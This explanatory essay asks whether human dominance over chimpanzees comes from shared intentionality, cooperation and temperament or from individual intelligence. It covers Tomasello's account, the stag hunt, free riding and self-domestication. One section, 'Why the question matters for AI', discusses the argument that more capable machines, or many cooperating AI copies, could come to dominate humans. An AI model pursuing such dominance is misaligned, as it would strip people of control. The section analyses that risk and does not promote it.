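# Shared intentionality and large-scale cooperation as the source of human dominance

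## What the cooperation account tries to explain

Shared intentionality is the capacity to attend to something, form a goal or make a commitment together with others, as a "we". Two people carrying a sofa downstairs rely on it. A family of theories in psychology and anthropology holds that humans dominate the planet because of this capacity and the norms and institutions people have built on it. A norm here is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect each other to follow and will enforce. An institution is an organised set of roles and norms that serves a purpose and outlasts the people who fill the roles. The main rival view is that humans dominate because of their individual intelligence.

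Chimpanzees are the usual comparison in both views. They are close relatives of humans, live in groups and make tools, yet they have very little control over their own future.

### Humans and chimpanzees in figures

The human and chimpanzee lines separated recently in evolutionary terms. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. An earlier genetic study, *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, puts it at about 7 million years ago.

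For roughly the first half of that time, brains in the human lineage hardly grew. According to *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara, 2025), expansion began about 2 to 2.5 million years ago with the genus *Homo*. The brains of its predecessor, *Australopithecus*, had stayed about the size of a modern chimpanzee's. *From fossils to mind*, a review of the fossil evidence, reports that the average volume inside the skull then rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to 1,350 in people today. The adult human brain weighs about 1,400 grams, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes it as three to four times larger than the brains of great apes.

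Much of this growth seems to have added more of the same kind of tissue. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* estimates that humans have about twice as many neurons in the cortex as other great apes, about 8 billion more, with the same layers and similar proportions of cell types. The growth was uneven, though. Amano and colleagues found enlargement in the prefrontal cortex and in the network of regions that people use to think about other minds. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses 20% of the daily energy intake, so a larger brain must have brought some benefit that outweighed the energy it used. Neither the uneven growth nor the energy use settles what that benefit was.

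Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans outnumber chimpanzees by roughly 20,000 to one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026. *Pan troglodytes, Chimpanzee* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), an assessment for the Red List of threatened species, gives estimates for four subspecies that add up to between 345,000 and 470,000 animals. The chimpanzee total is uncertain, though no plausible correction would bring the ratio anywhere near one. Surveyors mostly count the nests that chimpanzees build each night and estimate the population from those. CITES's *Great apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a draft report for the treaty on trade in endangered species, therefore leaves out infants, which don't build their own nests, and gives a range of 114,000 to 317,000 for the central African subspecies alone.

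Humans also live across a much wider range than other great apes. Chimpanzees have the widest distribution of any non-human great ape, at over 2.6 million square kilometres in 21 African countries, but this is less than 2% of the world's land. Humans live permanently on every continent except Antarctica.

Ecologists often prefer to compare species by biomass, the total weight of all their living members. *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (Our World in Data, 2025) reports that humans make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. The wild figure is the least certain because it relies on population reports for only about 6% of land mammal species, but those species account for most of the weight, and the share could change by only a few percentage points. If chimpanzees averaged 50 kilograms each, the figure the calculation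 uses for humans, all the world's chimpanzees would weigh less than 25,000 tonnes, compared with about 400 million tonnes for humans. Much of this gap is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined.

Dominance is better understood as an asymmetry of control than as a share of biomass. Cattle account for 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than people do, but humans decide how many cattle there are. Humans also determine, mostly without meaning to, how many chimpanzees there are. Humle and colleagues list poaching, forest clearing and disease as the main threats to chimpanzees, and expect the species to lose more than half its numbers between 1975 and 2050. Humans also provide what protection chimpanzees have, through parks, sanctuaries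 and laws. Nothing chimpanzees do has a comparable effect on the human population. A theory of human dominance has to explain this asymmetry, more than the number of humans.

### Two families of answer

One family of answers holds that individual humans are better at solving problems, and that their tools, numbers and ability to organise follow from that. There is evidence for such a difference. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) reviews experiments in which primates choose a suitable tool when the relevant feature is visible, such as its length, but often fail when the choice depends on gravity or support. In another experiment, a single reward could drop from either of two exits. Children of three or four held a hand under each exit, but apes did not. Someone who can prepare for two possible outcomes at once has an advantage in hunting, farming and war, even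 without help from others.

The other family of explanations holds that humans are better at sharing goals, dividing up tasks and holding each other to agreements, and that their power to solve problems is largely a result. Michael Tomasello, the psychologist who has done most to develop this idea, argues in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that many of the most powerful human ways of thinking arose to deal with other people. Objective thinking, for instance, would have come from the need to settle disputes between differing perspectives. He adds that individuals depend on things that groups have made, above all language, but also Arabic numerals and computers. A schoolchild who does long division is using a notation that took many people a long time to work out. Individuals look less impressive without such things. Laland and Seed report that children asked to make a tool unaided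 by bending a wire into a hook, which a crow has also done, do no better than other flexible tool-using species until they are eight or nine.

The two families are hard to separate by testing individuals, because every test draws on many abilities at once, and an adult who takes one has already had decades of other people's help. Laland and Seed side with neither. They conclude that no single trait, present in humans and absent in other animals, explains superior human cognition, and that the advantage comes from many strong abilities reinforcing each other. That seems right about cognition, but it leaves open how much the step from better cognition to a population of 8.2 billion depended on cooperation.

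### Pairs, bands and societies of strangers

Arguments about human cooperation often slide between activities that have little in common except the word.

The smallest cooperating group is a pair, or a few partners, with a joint goal. Each partner has the goal of acting together, and they all know that they share it. The philosopher Michael Bratman's example was two people painting a house. Each can see what the other is doing, and if one wanders off, the other notices at once.

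A band is a group of a few dozen to perhaps one or two hundred people who know each other's faces and histories, though they cannot watch each other all the time. Chimpanzees also live in groups of this size. Their communities average 35 members according to Humle and colleagues, and the largest known one has about 150. So living in groups of this size cannot explain the difference between the two species, but what the members do for each other might.

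Most people in a large society never meet, but they still rely on one another. A seller who accepts a banknote from a stranger is counting on millions of other people to accept it in turn. The philosopher John Searle used money as a standard case of what he called collective intentionality, which is shared intentionality at the scale of a whole cultural group. Cities, armies and global supply chains also depend on cooperation among strangers, as does most of the control over the planet that the figures record. But people had spread over most of the world's land before there were any cities, so the human range may need a different explanation from human numbers.

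The main theories explain cooperation at different scales. Tomasello's account of shared intentionality begins with pairs and then extends to cultural groups, including what he calls "in-group strangers". Theories of temperament mostly explain cooperation within bands. They attribute it to social tolerance, the readiness to stay near others and share food or space with them without aggression or fear. They trace this tolerance to selection against aggressive individuals or to a history of shared childcare. Theories of norms and institutions explain cooperation among strangers. In one of them, cultural group selection, norms spread because the groups that have them outcompete, absorb or serve as models for other groups. The view that individual intelligence comes first isn't tied to a particular scale, since clever individuals should see the benefits of working together wherever there are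 any.

So evidence for one theory can easily be irrelevant to another. An experiment in which two toddlers work a machine together provides a good deal of evidence about cooperation in pairs, but very little about why people pay taxes.

### The free-rider problem

Any theory that attributes human dominance to cooperation has to explain why people don't become free riders, who benefit from a group effort without contributing their share.

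Suppose ten households could dig a ditch to bring water to their village. Each household can put in one day of work, and each day of digging saves the village three days of carrying water, spread equally over all ten. If everybody digs, every household gives up one day and saves three, a net gain of two. But a household's own day of digging saves it only 0.3 days. If it stays at home while the other nine dig, it still saves 2.7 days and gives up nothing. Each household therefore does better by staying at home, however many of the others dig, but if they all stay at home, the ditch doesn't get dug.

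The households fully understand their situation, so more intelligence wouldn't remove the temptation to shirk, and might make it easier to spot. But intelligence could help them devise rules that change the incentives, such as a fine for absentees, and see that a reputation for shirking would hurt them more in the long run than a day's digging.

Some forms of cooperation give nobody a reason to defect. If everyone else drives on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right. Tomasello treats conventions this way, as devices for coordination among strangers to which individuals simply conform. When people can gain by defecting, something more has to hold the group together, and what can do so depends on the group's size. For pairs, he points to joint commitment, in which one person proposes, the other agrees, and each then has the right to rebuke the other for slacking or taking too much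 of the spoils. In a band, gossip can serve much the same purpose, because a shirker will need his neighbours again.

Neither mechanism works well among strangers, since the person cheated may never see the cheat again. Tomasello's answer is a collective commitment to social norms, which obliges members to follow the norms and to enforce them on others. People really do this, but the explanation is incomplete. Confronting a cheat takes time and can be dangerous, while the whole group benefits, so everyone would prefer that somebody else did it. The free-rider problem has then moved from the digging to the enforcement, and a theory of large societies has to explain what stops it there.

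### Cooperation and cumulative culture

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. It and cooperation can each exist without the other, although discussions of human success often treat them as the same thing or assume that cooperation automatically produces cumulative culture.

Ants cooperate on a huge scale, but ant colonies don't inherit techniques that earlier colonies improved. Techniques can also improve without cooperation. A potter can study a rival's pots, copy the glaze and improve on it without the rival's consent. Over enough generations of this, the craft advances among people who share no goal. This requires accurate copying, and humans copy so closely that they include useless steps. In an experiment that Laland and Seed describe, a demonstrator pointlessly tapped a box before raking out a reward. People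 copied the tapping, while chimpanzees left it out. Copying every step is unnecessary with a simple box, but it may be the safest policy for a technique whose workings nobody can see, such as processing a poisonous plant.

In practice, cooperation and cultural learning support each other. Teaching is cooperative because the teacher spends effort to help the pupil, and a pupil who can assume that the teacher means to help will learn faster. Tomasello puts cooperation first. In his account, adults teach children how things *should* be done, children conform, and the result is a "ratchet" that preserves each improvement until the next one.

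Some researchers think that chimpanzees and orangutans form joint goals and make commitments. Tomasello replies that, if they do, it is unclear why they haven't produced anything like human culture. His reply has some force, but other apes may share goals to some degree and lack something else, such as accurate copying or language. In that case, sharing goals would be at most necessary for human culture, and the cooperation account would attribute to shared goals what was actually due to copying.

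### Why the question matters for AI

People who worry about advanced AI, most famously Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on its dangers, often cite the step from chimpanzee to human. Over a few million years, the brain grew to three or four times the size but kept much the same design. That change looks small, yet it gave humans control of the planet. They argue that if so little extra intelligence had such a large effect, machines somewhat more intelligent than humans might come to dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees.

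There are two inferences here, and someone could accept either without the other. The first is that capability can jump suddenly after a modest change in the underlying mechanisms. The second is that whoever is more intelligent ends up in charge.

The cooperation account challenges the inferences about both power and speed by disputing what humans gained. A lone human in the Congo basin, with no tools and no upbringing among other people, would not dominate the local chimpanzees and might well not survive an encounter with them. If the decisive gain was the ability to act together, then better individual reasoning did not put humans in charge, and a single very clever machine would lack the advantage humans had. If the decisive gain was cumulative culture, the account weakens the inference about speed more than the inference about power. Developers train language models on a vast store of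 human writing, so these systems started with an inheritance that chimpanzees never had, and they cannot get the same boost from it a second time.

AI systems can run as many copies. If those copies cooperate more easily than people do, the cooperation account makes a large population of machines look more threatening, even though it makes a single machine look less so. Defenders of the original argument can also reply that the ability to cooperate is a product of intelligence, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would gain it too. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is true and whether the human record can show it.

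## Shared intentionality: Tomasello's account

Michael Tomasello's account of shared intentionality revises his earlier theory. In 1993 he and his colleagues argued that human culture depends on understanding other people's intentions. A child who can see what an adult is trying to do can learn to use the adult's tools and words. Later experiments showed that some other primates also understand a good deal about what others see and intend, yet they don't collaborate or build up a culture as human children do. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) therefore proposed that human collaboration and culture also depend on shared intentionality, and that only humans have a biological adaptation for activities with shared goals and jointly made plans.

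Their model of action comes from engineering. A thermostat has a target temperature, can switch on a heater, and measures whether the room has reached the target. A person who wants a box open likewise has a goal, chooses a means and watches the result. The goal can include who does the job. If a child is walking towards the box with her new scissors and someone else opens it first, she will be pleased if she only wanted it open, but upset if she wanted to cut it open herself. If she wanted to open it with her father, she will be disappointed if he opens it alone. A joint goal is of this kind, because what each partner wants includes the other's part in it.

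### What a joint agency requires

In his entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Tomasello calls partners who act in this way a "joint agency". Take two people collecting wild honey, one of whom smokes out the bees while the other climbs up and cuts the comb. They form a joint agency under these conditions:

1. Each has the goal that they get the honey together. This is the joint goal.
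2. They know together that they both have this goal, so it is part of their common ground.
3. Each has a role and coordinates it with the other's.
4. They attend together to whatever matters for the goal, but each has a separate perspective. The climber sees the comb, and the smoker sees where the bees are going.
5. They may make a joint commitment to the trip, with the right to rebuke that comes with it.

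Because their perspectives differ, each partner knows things that would help the other. Ideally, they share this knowledge by pointing or speaking.

Common ground requires more than each partner knowing the other's goal. If each has heard from a third person that the other wants to go for honey, but neither knows that the other has heard, each may still wait for the other to bring it up. Each must also know that the other knows, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) admit that nobody has found an easy way to formulate this requirement. They use "common ground" to cover the various forms of joint attention and mutual expectation that people manage in practice.

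Tomasello has not always treated commitment as essential to collaboration. The website Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quotes him in 2008 as calling a joint goal and a joint commitment the sine qua non of collaboration. In the encyclopedia entry, commitment is something partners may add because they could be tempted to drop out. The philosophers he draws on disagree about whether collaboration requires commitment.

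### Bratman, Gilbert and Searle

These philosophers wanted to know how acting together differs from several people acting at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example from John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, so the difference can't be in the movements.

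Michael Bratman explains acting together in terms of individual plans that are linked in the right way. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, sets out five conditions for two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they travel there together. Each intends that they do so partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, only as long as the other does. All of this is more or less out in the open between them. Bratman claims that these conditions are sufficient for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary.

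Margaret Gilbert thinks that plans leave out what partners owe each other. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, which suggests that he has an obligation to her. Gilbert attributes this to a joint commitment, which people enter by openly expressing their readiness and can leave only if everyone agrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find this restriction on leaving too strong. Bratman's counterexample to Gilbert is a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play well together, so he treats obligations as common in shared activity but not essential to it. He also describes two men raiding a village, one of whom is slacking off, where it is hard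 to see how the slacker could have an obligation to loot. Gilbert replies that the slacker does have an obligation, but not a moral one.

Searle thinks a shared intention, or "we-intention", is a basic kind of mental state that can't be built out of individual intentions. It exists in one person's head and doesn't depend on anyone else. Someone who pushes a stalled car with the thought "we are pushing the car" has a we-intention even if the stranger beside him is only stretching his calves.

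Tomasello uses Bratman's linked goals and roles, Gilbert's commitment and right to rebuke, and Searle's idea that institutions exist because people collectively accept them. But the choice between them affects the evolutionary argument. If Bratman is right, a species that could already plan and understand other minds may have been only a few steps from shared intentionality, and partial forms of it in other apes would be unsurprising. If we-intentions are basic, evolution had to produce a separate kind of mental state. Searle doesn't think this happened only in humans, and *Human Social Reality and Language* lists beaver dams and birds' nests among the typical products of collective intentionality. Tomasello's claim that shared intentionality is unique to humans depends on a more demanding definition, in which partners know together what they are both trying to do.

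### Foraging with partners

Most evolutionary theories of cooperation start from altruism and aim to explain why anyone would help others to their own detriment. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues start from collaboration that benefits everyone involved. Their interdependence hypothesis is that early humans reached a point where they could no longer feed themselves alone. Other apes may look for food together, but each gathers and eats its own. The one possible exception is that some chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups.

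Tomasello and his colleagues suggest that the change began about 2 million years ago, when a cooler, drier climate opened up the landscape and ground-living monkeys spread and competed with early humans for plant foods. Early humans could have responded by scavenging large carcasses, which would have taken several individuals because other carnivores wanted them too. Scavenging later gave way to active hunting, perhaps around 800,000 years ago. The evidence that people brought large prey back to a home base dates from at least 400,000 to 200,000 years ago.

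Anyone who depended on partners had a reason to choose them carefully and to help good ones in trouble. Individuals who hogged a carcass or hung back from dangerous work would lose partners, and so lose meals. The paper expresses the reason for helping with an inequality from the biologist Gilbert Roberts, in which helping is worthwhile when *sB* > *C*. *C* is what the helper gives up, *B* is the benefit, and *s* is the helper's stake in the partner. If a partner's survival would eventually bring the helper 1.3 extra offspring, help is worth giving even if it means having 1.2 fewer otherwise. The partner doesn't have to return the favour, only to keep foraging with the helper, which benefits both. The paper acknowledges that everyone would still prefer somebody else to do the helping.

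### The stag hunt

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues model early foraging as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together. The paper gives no payoffs, but as an illustration, a stag could be worth 4 to each hunter and a hare 3, with nothing for a hunter who goes after the stag alone.

| One hunter's payoff | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
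|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

If the partner joins with probability *p*, hunting the stag is worth 4*p* on average. This beats the certain 3 only if *p* is above 0.75.

Each household that needed a ditch did better by staying at home, whatever the others did. A hunter, by contrast, does best by going after the stag if the other hunter is going too. But if both are hunting hares, neither gains by switching alone, so doubt about what the other will do can keep them at 3 each when both would prefer 4.

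Suppose two hunters, Anna and Karl, both see a stag. It is worth 4 to each if they hunt it together and nothing to someone who hunts it alone, while hunting hares always yields 3. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will go for the stag, it is worth 2.4 on average, so both keep to hares. Learning privately that Karl would like to hunt the stag doesn't help Anna much. He will go only if he is more than 75% sure of her, and she has no reason to think he is. Her estimate of him depends on his estimate of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects. A quick exchange of words helps because each knows that the other heard it. If this raises their confidence to 95%, the stag is worth 3.8 to each. They also have good reason to believe each other, since a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does and gains nothing by lying.

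Common ground gets the hunt started, but a hunter may later be tempted to leave. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Anna will come across easier prey worth 5 to her. If she does, she will leave, and Karl will get nothing. Karl expects her to stay with a probability of only 70%, which makes the stag worth 2.8 to him, so he hunts hares instead. Now suppose that Anna makes a commitment, and that breaking it would reduce her payoff by 2 through rebukes and lost partners. Leaving would then bring her only 3, so she would stay for the stag, and Karl can safely join her. Anna also benefits from her commitment, because without it there would be no stag hunt.

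The game also suggests why chimpanzees might manage without any of this. A chimpanzee that joins a monkey hunt gives up very little, because the figs it was heading for will still be there later. If the alternative it gives up is worth 0.4 instead of 3, joining is the better choice whenever the chance that another chimpanzee joins is above 10%. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why chimpanzees in one experiment rushed for the better food without checking on their partners. They argue that early humans came to lose too much from a failed hunt to simply assume that their partners would join.

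Critics have questioned whether the stag hunt fits either chimpanzees or humans. In a comment published with the paper, Ian Gilby, who studies wild chimpanzees, argues that chimpanzees give up almost nothing to hunt monkeys. Each male hunts for himself, and his efforts happen to improve the others' chances. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes questions what the stag would be in scavenging, where the usual gain is marrow and the contents of a skull, which can't escape. Tomasello and his coauthors reply that they meant the stag hunt as a metaphor. The hare can stand for energy, safety or time, and the stag for a carcass that several individuals defend together. They also cite whale hunters in Indonesia, who get more food from joint hunts than from fishing alone, but at greater risk.

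This reply makes the model easier to defend but less informative. If the hare can stand for any sacrifice, lions and wolves also play stag hunts, and the game can't explain why only humans evolved joint goals. The hypothesis then depends on the claim that early humans could not survive without partners. Tomasello and his coauthors say that the fossil and archaeological record is far from definitive, and they describe their account as speculative.

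The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with the core of the hypothesis but thinks it underestimates free riding. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues argue that free riding was not much of a problem in groups of two or three, because the hunt would fail without every member. Sterelny points out that each hunter would still prefer someone else to stand closest to the leopard. A hunt that depends on everyone fails as soon as one person loses his nerve. Extra hunters make success more reliable but also allow some to hang back. If he is right, groups must have had some way to punish or exclude shirkers almost from the start.

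### Skill, motive and new ways of thinking

Anna and Karl must be able to work out what the other expects, but they must also want to hunt together. A willing partner without this skill couldn't follow the plan, and someone who had the skill but no wish to share could use it to outwit others. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues therefore describe two lines of development that come together in the first 14 months of life. One, which humans share with other apes, leads to understanding others as agents with goals. The other is a motive to share emotions, experiences and activities, which they think only humans have. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) say that infants begin to take turns exchanging smiles and sounds with adults at around two months. At about nine months, this sharing extends to objects and events that both can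 see.

How much each line contributes is open to dispute. *The interpersonal foundations of thinking* (2005), a commentary on the original proposal, emphasizes emotional sharing of experience more than shared intentions. If that is correct, the motive to share experience may have contributed much of the effect, and Tomasello's account moves closer to theories that explain human cooperation by temperament.

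Tomasello also traces several kinds of thinking to the demands of acting together. One is recursive thinking, or thinking about what others think about one's own thoughts. Anna needs it to decide whether Karl is sure enough that she will go for the stag to go for it himself.

Another is objective thinking. The honey collectors need it when the one with the smoke believes the bees are calm while the other is getting stung. To decide what to do, they need a concept of how things are, regardless of how things look to either collector.

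Obligations come from the roles in a joint activity. If the honey collectors both know how the smoking should be done, they can hold anyone who does it to that standard. The climber who complains about thin smoke will have to accept the same complaint when it is his turn to do the smoking. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues suggest that people understand a joint activity from a bird's-eye view, in which anyone could fill any role. They describe guilt as a judgement a person passes on himself on behalf of the group.

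These derivations show that the abilities are useful in collaboration, but they might have evolved for something else. Recursive thinking also helps someone deceive a rival who expects to be deceived. A lone hunter benefits from distinguishing how a footprint looks from what made it. The argument about obligation is more convincing, since it's hard to see how a sense of what it owes to others would help a solitary animal.

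### From foraging parties to cultural groups

Tomasello uses "joint intentionality" for the temporary "we" of a hunting party, which ended with the hunt, and "collective intentionality" for the lasting "we" of a cultural group. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera date the first cultural groups to about 150,000 years ago. According to the interdependence hypothesis, populations grew and groups competed, so people had to cooperate with members of their own group whom they barely knew.

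They needed some way to tell who had the right skills and could be trusted, and shared practices provided one. Two strangers who talk, cook and net fish in the same way probably grew up in the same society, so they can start fishing together at once. These conventions are more than common habits, because people know there are other ways to net fish but expect everyone in the group to use this one and to expect the same of others.

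In this account, norms are standardised versions of the judgements partners had already made about each other. For example, "you didn't do your share" became "people here do their share". Institutions then gave individuals new rights and duties, such as those of a chief. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues place cultural group selection late in this sequence, because people had to be able to create norms and institutions before any could spread.

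Sterelny objects to the timing. He thinks people identified with groups by perhaps 75,000 years ago, judging by symbolic objects and regional styles. But cooperation with strangers became a serious problem, and competition between groups intense, only with farming, more than 60,000 years later. In his words, "Group-mindedness comes before large groups." Tomasello and his colleagues reply that groups were already growing between 400,000 and 150,000 years ago. Their evidence is indirect, because it relies on how brain proportions relate to group size in living primates. They also allow that groups may have grown before regular conflict began, with group markers at first helping people choose partners within their own society. That is plausible, but it means that competition between groups may not have been needed to start the process.

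### Does a capacity for joint goals explain states?

Searle has the most detailed account of how a small capacity could support large institutions. In *The Construction of Social Reality* he called collective intentionality "the central span on the bridge from physics to society". He calls a role that depends on people's acceptance, such as that of money, a "status function", and gives it the general form "X counts as Y in context C". People can apply the formula to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract may count as a marriage. Searle thinks all this requires language, because people create a status by representing it as already existing.

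It is less clear that accepting a banknote and carrying out a joint plan involve the same capacity. *Institutions without actions* criticises Searle for using one notion for two quite different acts, pushing a car together and giving something a status. The people pushing the car share a goal and adjust to each other, whereas a shopkeeper who takes a banknote needs only to expect that other people will take it later. Bratman limits his own theory to small-scale activities.

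States don't require most of their members to share their goals either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an American graduate student in physics who is funded because the government wants to win the space race. The student does useful work for the space programme but cares only about a career and a mortgage. A conscript may contribute to a war he hopes his country will lose. These people do what the state needs because of pay, habit or fear of punishment. Smaller groups inside the state, such as a cabinet or a tax office, may well have joint goals, but something other than a shared goal has to connect them to everyone else.

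On Tomasello's own account, people had the capacity for collective intentionality tens of thousands of years before there were any states. Shared intentionality may have made states possible, but it can't by itself explain why they appeared when they did, or why many societies never formed one.

Shared intentionality may still help explain how institutions outlast their members. People who understand roles from a bird's-eye view can separate a role from whoever fills it. A village can replace a dead chief without inventing the position again, and a tax collector's demand carries the same authority when a stranger takes over the job. But this doesn't explain why people obey the new chief or pay the new collector when they could gain by refusing.

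## Temperament: tolerance, reduced aggression and shared childcare

According to temperament theories, human cooperation began with a change in emotion and motive. Two hunters who understand each other's plans may still be unable to hunt together if the stronger one always takes the meat. On this view, our ancestors became slower to attack, more relaxed around food and more interested in what others felt, and could then use minds much like those of other apes for shared goals.

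The temperament explanation has two main versions. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, selection worked against aggressive individuals, much as it does when people breed tame animals. The other version starts from cooperative breeding, in which individuals other than the parents regularly help raise the young. The proposed dates for these changes are more than a million years apart.

### Reactive and proactive aggression

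Scholars have compared humans to domesticated animals for more than 2,000 years. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* explains that biologists often dismissed the idea because nobody had proposed a mechanism or a way to test it. Its leading proponents today are Brian Hare and Richard Wrangham. Hare calls his account "survival of the friendliest". Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021) summarise it in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* as the claim that selection in late human evolution mainly favoured helpfulness within the group over aggression.

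To reconcile reduced aggression with war and murder, Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, separates two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is impulsive, such as punching a stranger for spilling a beer, while proactive aggression is premeditated, such as waiting outside the stranger's house a week later with a knife. The two depend on different brain mechanisms, so selection could reduce one without changing the other. Wrangham reports that aggressive conflict within groups is 100 to 1,000 times rarer in humans than in wild chimpanzees and bonobos. Deaths from conflict between groups, however, are about as common among mobile hunter-gatherers as among chimpanzees.

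In most primate groups with several adult males, reactive aggression helps a male reproduce, because the alpha male wins his position by beating the others one at a time and fathers more young than they do. Wrangham thinks this aggression stopped being an advantage when language let weaker males plot against the alpha. Chimpanzees sometimes kill in groups, but one chimpanzee can't tell another whom it wants to kill, find out whether the other agrees, or arrange a time and place. People can do all of this and then ambush the victim when he can't fight back, so the killers run little risk. Anthropologists have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and bullies are common victims.

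Wrangham uses the same reasoning against Tomasello's account of joint foraging, in which greedy hunters lose their partners and go hungry. Wrangham argues that a strong enough male wouldn't need partners because he could take food from those who hunted together, as a male lion feeds on the females' kills. Refusing to hunt with him works only if the others can also stop him from taking what they catch. This objection is serious and fits Sterelny's point that groups must have had some way to deal with shirkers almost from the start.

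Nobody knows how often such executions happened, but they could have been rare. Suppose people with a heritable tendency to violent rage had, on average, 0.1% fewer children than everyone else. In the simplest model of selection, the tendency would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. But the 0.1% is a net figure that already counts any extra children bullies had because of their aggression. If they fathered many extra children before anyone killed them, executions would have had to be common.

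Wrangham's theory also has trouble explaining where shared intentionality came from. He says the killers must share explicit intentions, and he calls their conspiracy a form of collective intentionality. On his account, then, our ancestors could already plan together before their aggression declined. A calmer temperament may have let them plan together in more areas of life, but it can't have produced the ability. Hare's theory of general selection for friendliness avoids this difficulty, but then something else must have stopped the strongest males from taking what they wanted.

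### The fox experiment

Fossils don't preserve temperament, so the case for self-domestication depends on physical traits that supposedly come with tameness. Domesticated mammals often have shorter faces, smaller teeth, floppy ears and white patches. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome, and a Russian experiment with silver foxes is the best-known evidence that tameness causes it.

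The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the fox experiment in Novosibirsk in 1959 and soon recruited Lyudmila Trut, who became its lead researcher (Dugatkin, 2018). They started with 30 male and 100 female foxes and bred those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. They chose about the tamest 10% of each generation, according to *Human Social Evolution*. Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* (2017) reports that one fox was wagging his tail by the fourth generation. By the sixth, about 2% of the pups licked Trut's hand, rolled over for belly rubs and cried when people left, and by the seventh, 10% did. Some also had floppy ears, curly tails and piebald coats, and Belyaev concluded that selecting for behaviour alone had changed their bodies.

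Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) object in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that these foxes were never wild. Their ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the late 1800s and selected for unusual coats. A promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. A photograph from 1922 shows him holding a silver fox in his arms. Canadian farm foxes already had white spots and, occasionally, floppy ears. The paper also examines how often these traits occur in the Russian foxes.

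| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Spots and curled tails are much more common in the tame foxes, but the ears hardly differ. Both populations descend from few animals, so chance alone could produce even large differences. A stronger test would be whether the tamest foxes are also the most likely to have spots, but Lord and colleagues found no data showing that they are.

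In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues accept some of these points about the foxes but argue that the criteria for a domestication trait are too strict and exclude features that most domesticated animals share. They would count any consistent difference from wild relatives, such as a smaller brain. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answer that many of these comparisons use the wrong wild animal. One study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which themselves descend from early domestic horses.

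Supporters also cite a repeat of the experiment with rats. *The domestication of the larynx* describes the rats as wild-caught and reports that breeding them for tameness again brought changes nobody had selected for. Lord and colleagues say that these rats had been living close to people. Researchers have now measured the foxes' skulls directly, though in small samples. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that the two kinds of farm fox differ less from each other than either does from wild foxes.

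The experiment still shows that breeding can make a population much tamer within about ten generations, at least when some of its members are already fairly tame. The evidence that tameness brings changes in anatomy is much weaker, and the argument about humans relies on the reverse inference, from skull shape to temperament.

### Skulls and genes

Archaeologists recognise domesticated animals by their smaller bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, smaller differences between the sexes, and smaller brains. Wrangham reports that *Homo sapiens* has all of these features, although brains didn't shrink until the end of the last ice age and researchers dispute the significance of that change. The earliest known *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco about 315,000 years ago, already had short faces, small teeth and reduced brow ridges. *From Physical Aggression to Verbal Behavior* instead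 dates the skeletal signs of lower aggression to about 80,000 years ago, when cultural artefacts also became more common. The fossils are a weak test of a hypothesis that fits either date. Wrangham accepts that the features could be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression. Softer food, for example, might have led to smaller teeth.

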